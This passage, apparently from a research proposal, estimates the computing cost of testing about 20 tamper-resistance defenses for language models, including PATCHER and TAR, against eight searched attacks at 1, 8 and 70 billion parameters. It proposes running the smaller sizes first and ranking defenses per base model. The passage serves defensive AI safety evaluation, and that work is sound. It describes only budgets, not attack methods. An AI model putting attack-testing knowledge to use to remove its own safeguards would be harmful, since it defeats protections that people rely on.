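|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.08 | 400 | $1,200 |
| 8 billion | 0.64 | 3,200 | $9,600 |
| 70 billion | 5.6 | 28,100 | $84,000 |

The total is about $95,000 for one family, and a second family would double it. Many trials would be shorter than the estimate assumes, but it leaves out training the defenses, generating and grading answers, and any efficiency lost by splitting a model across processors. Training with PATCHER at its published settings would take roughly as much computation as eight of the longest attack trials, so training the defenses need not make up most of the cost, although methods like TAR may need far more memory. The researchers would also need time to find good settings for 20 defenses at three model sizes, which could be harder to fund than the computing.

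The researchers could run the two smaller sizes first for about $11,000. If the ranking changed substantially between 1 and 8 billion parameters, they would have little reason to expect the 8-billion-parameter ranking to hold at 70 billion, and they might study the cause before paying for the largest models.

Until someone runs such a study, a leaderboard's maintainers should rank defenses separately for each base model. They could also check the leading defenses on a larger model. Running all eight searched attacks on one 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,400, or about $21,000 for the top three defenses and an undefended model. The defenses' developers would have to supply the large checkpoints or help the maintainers train them.
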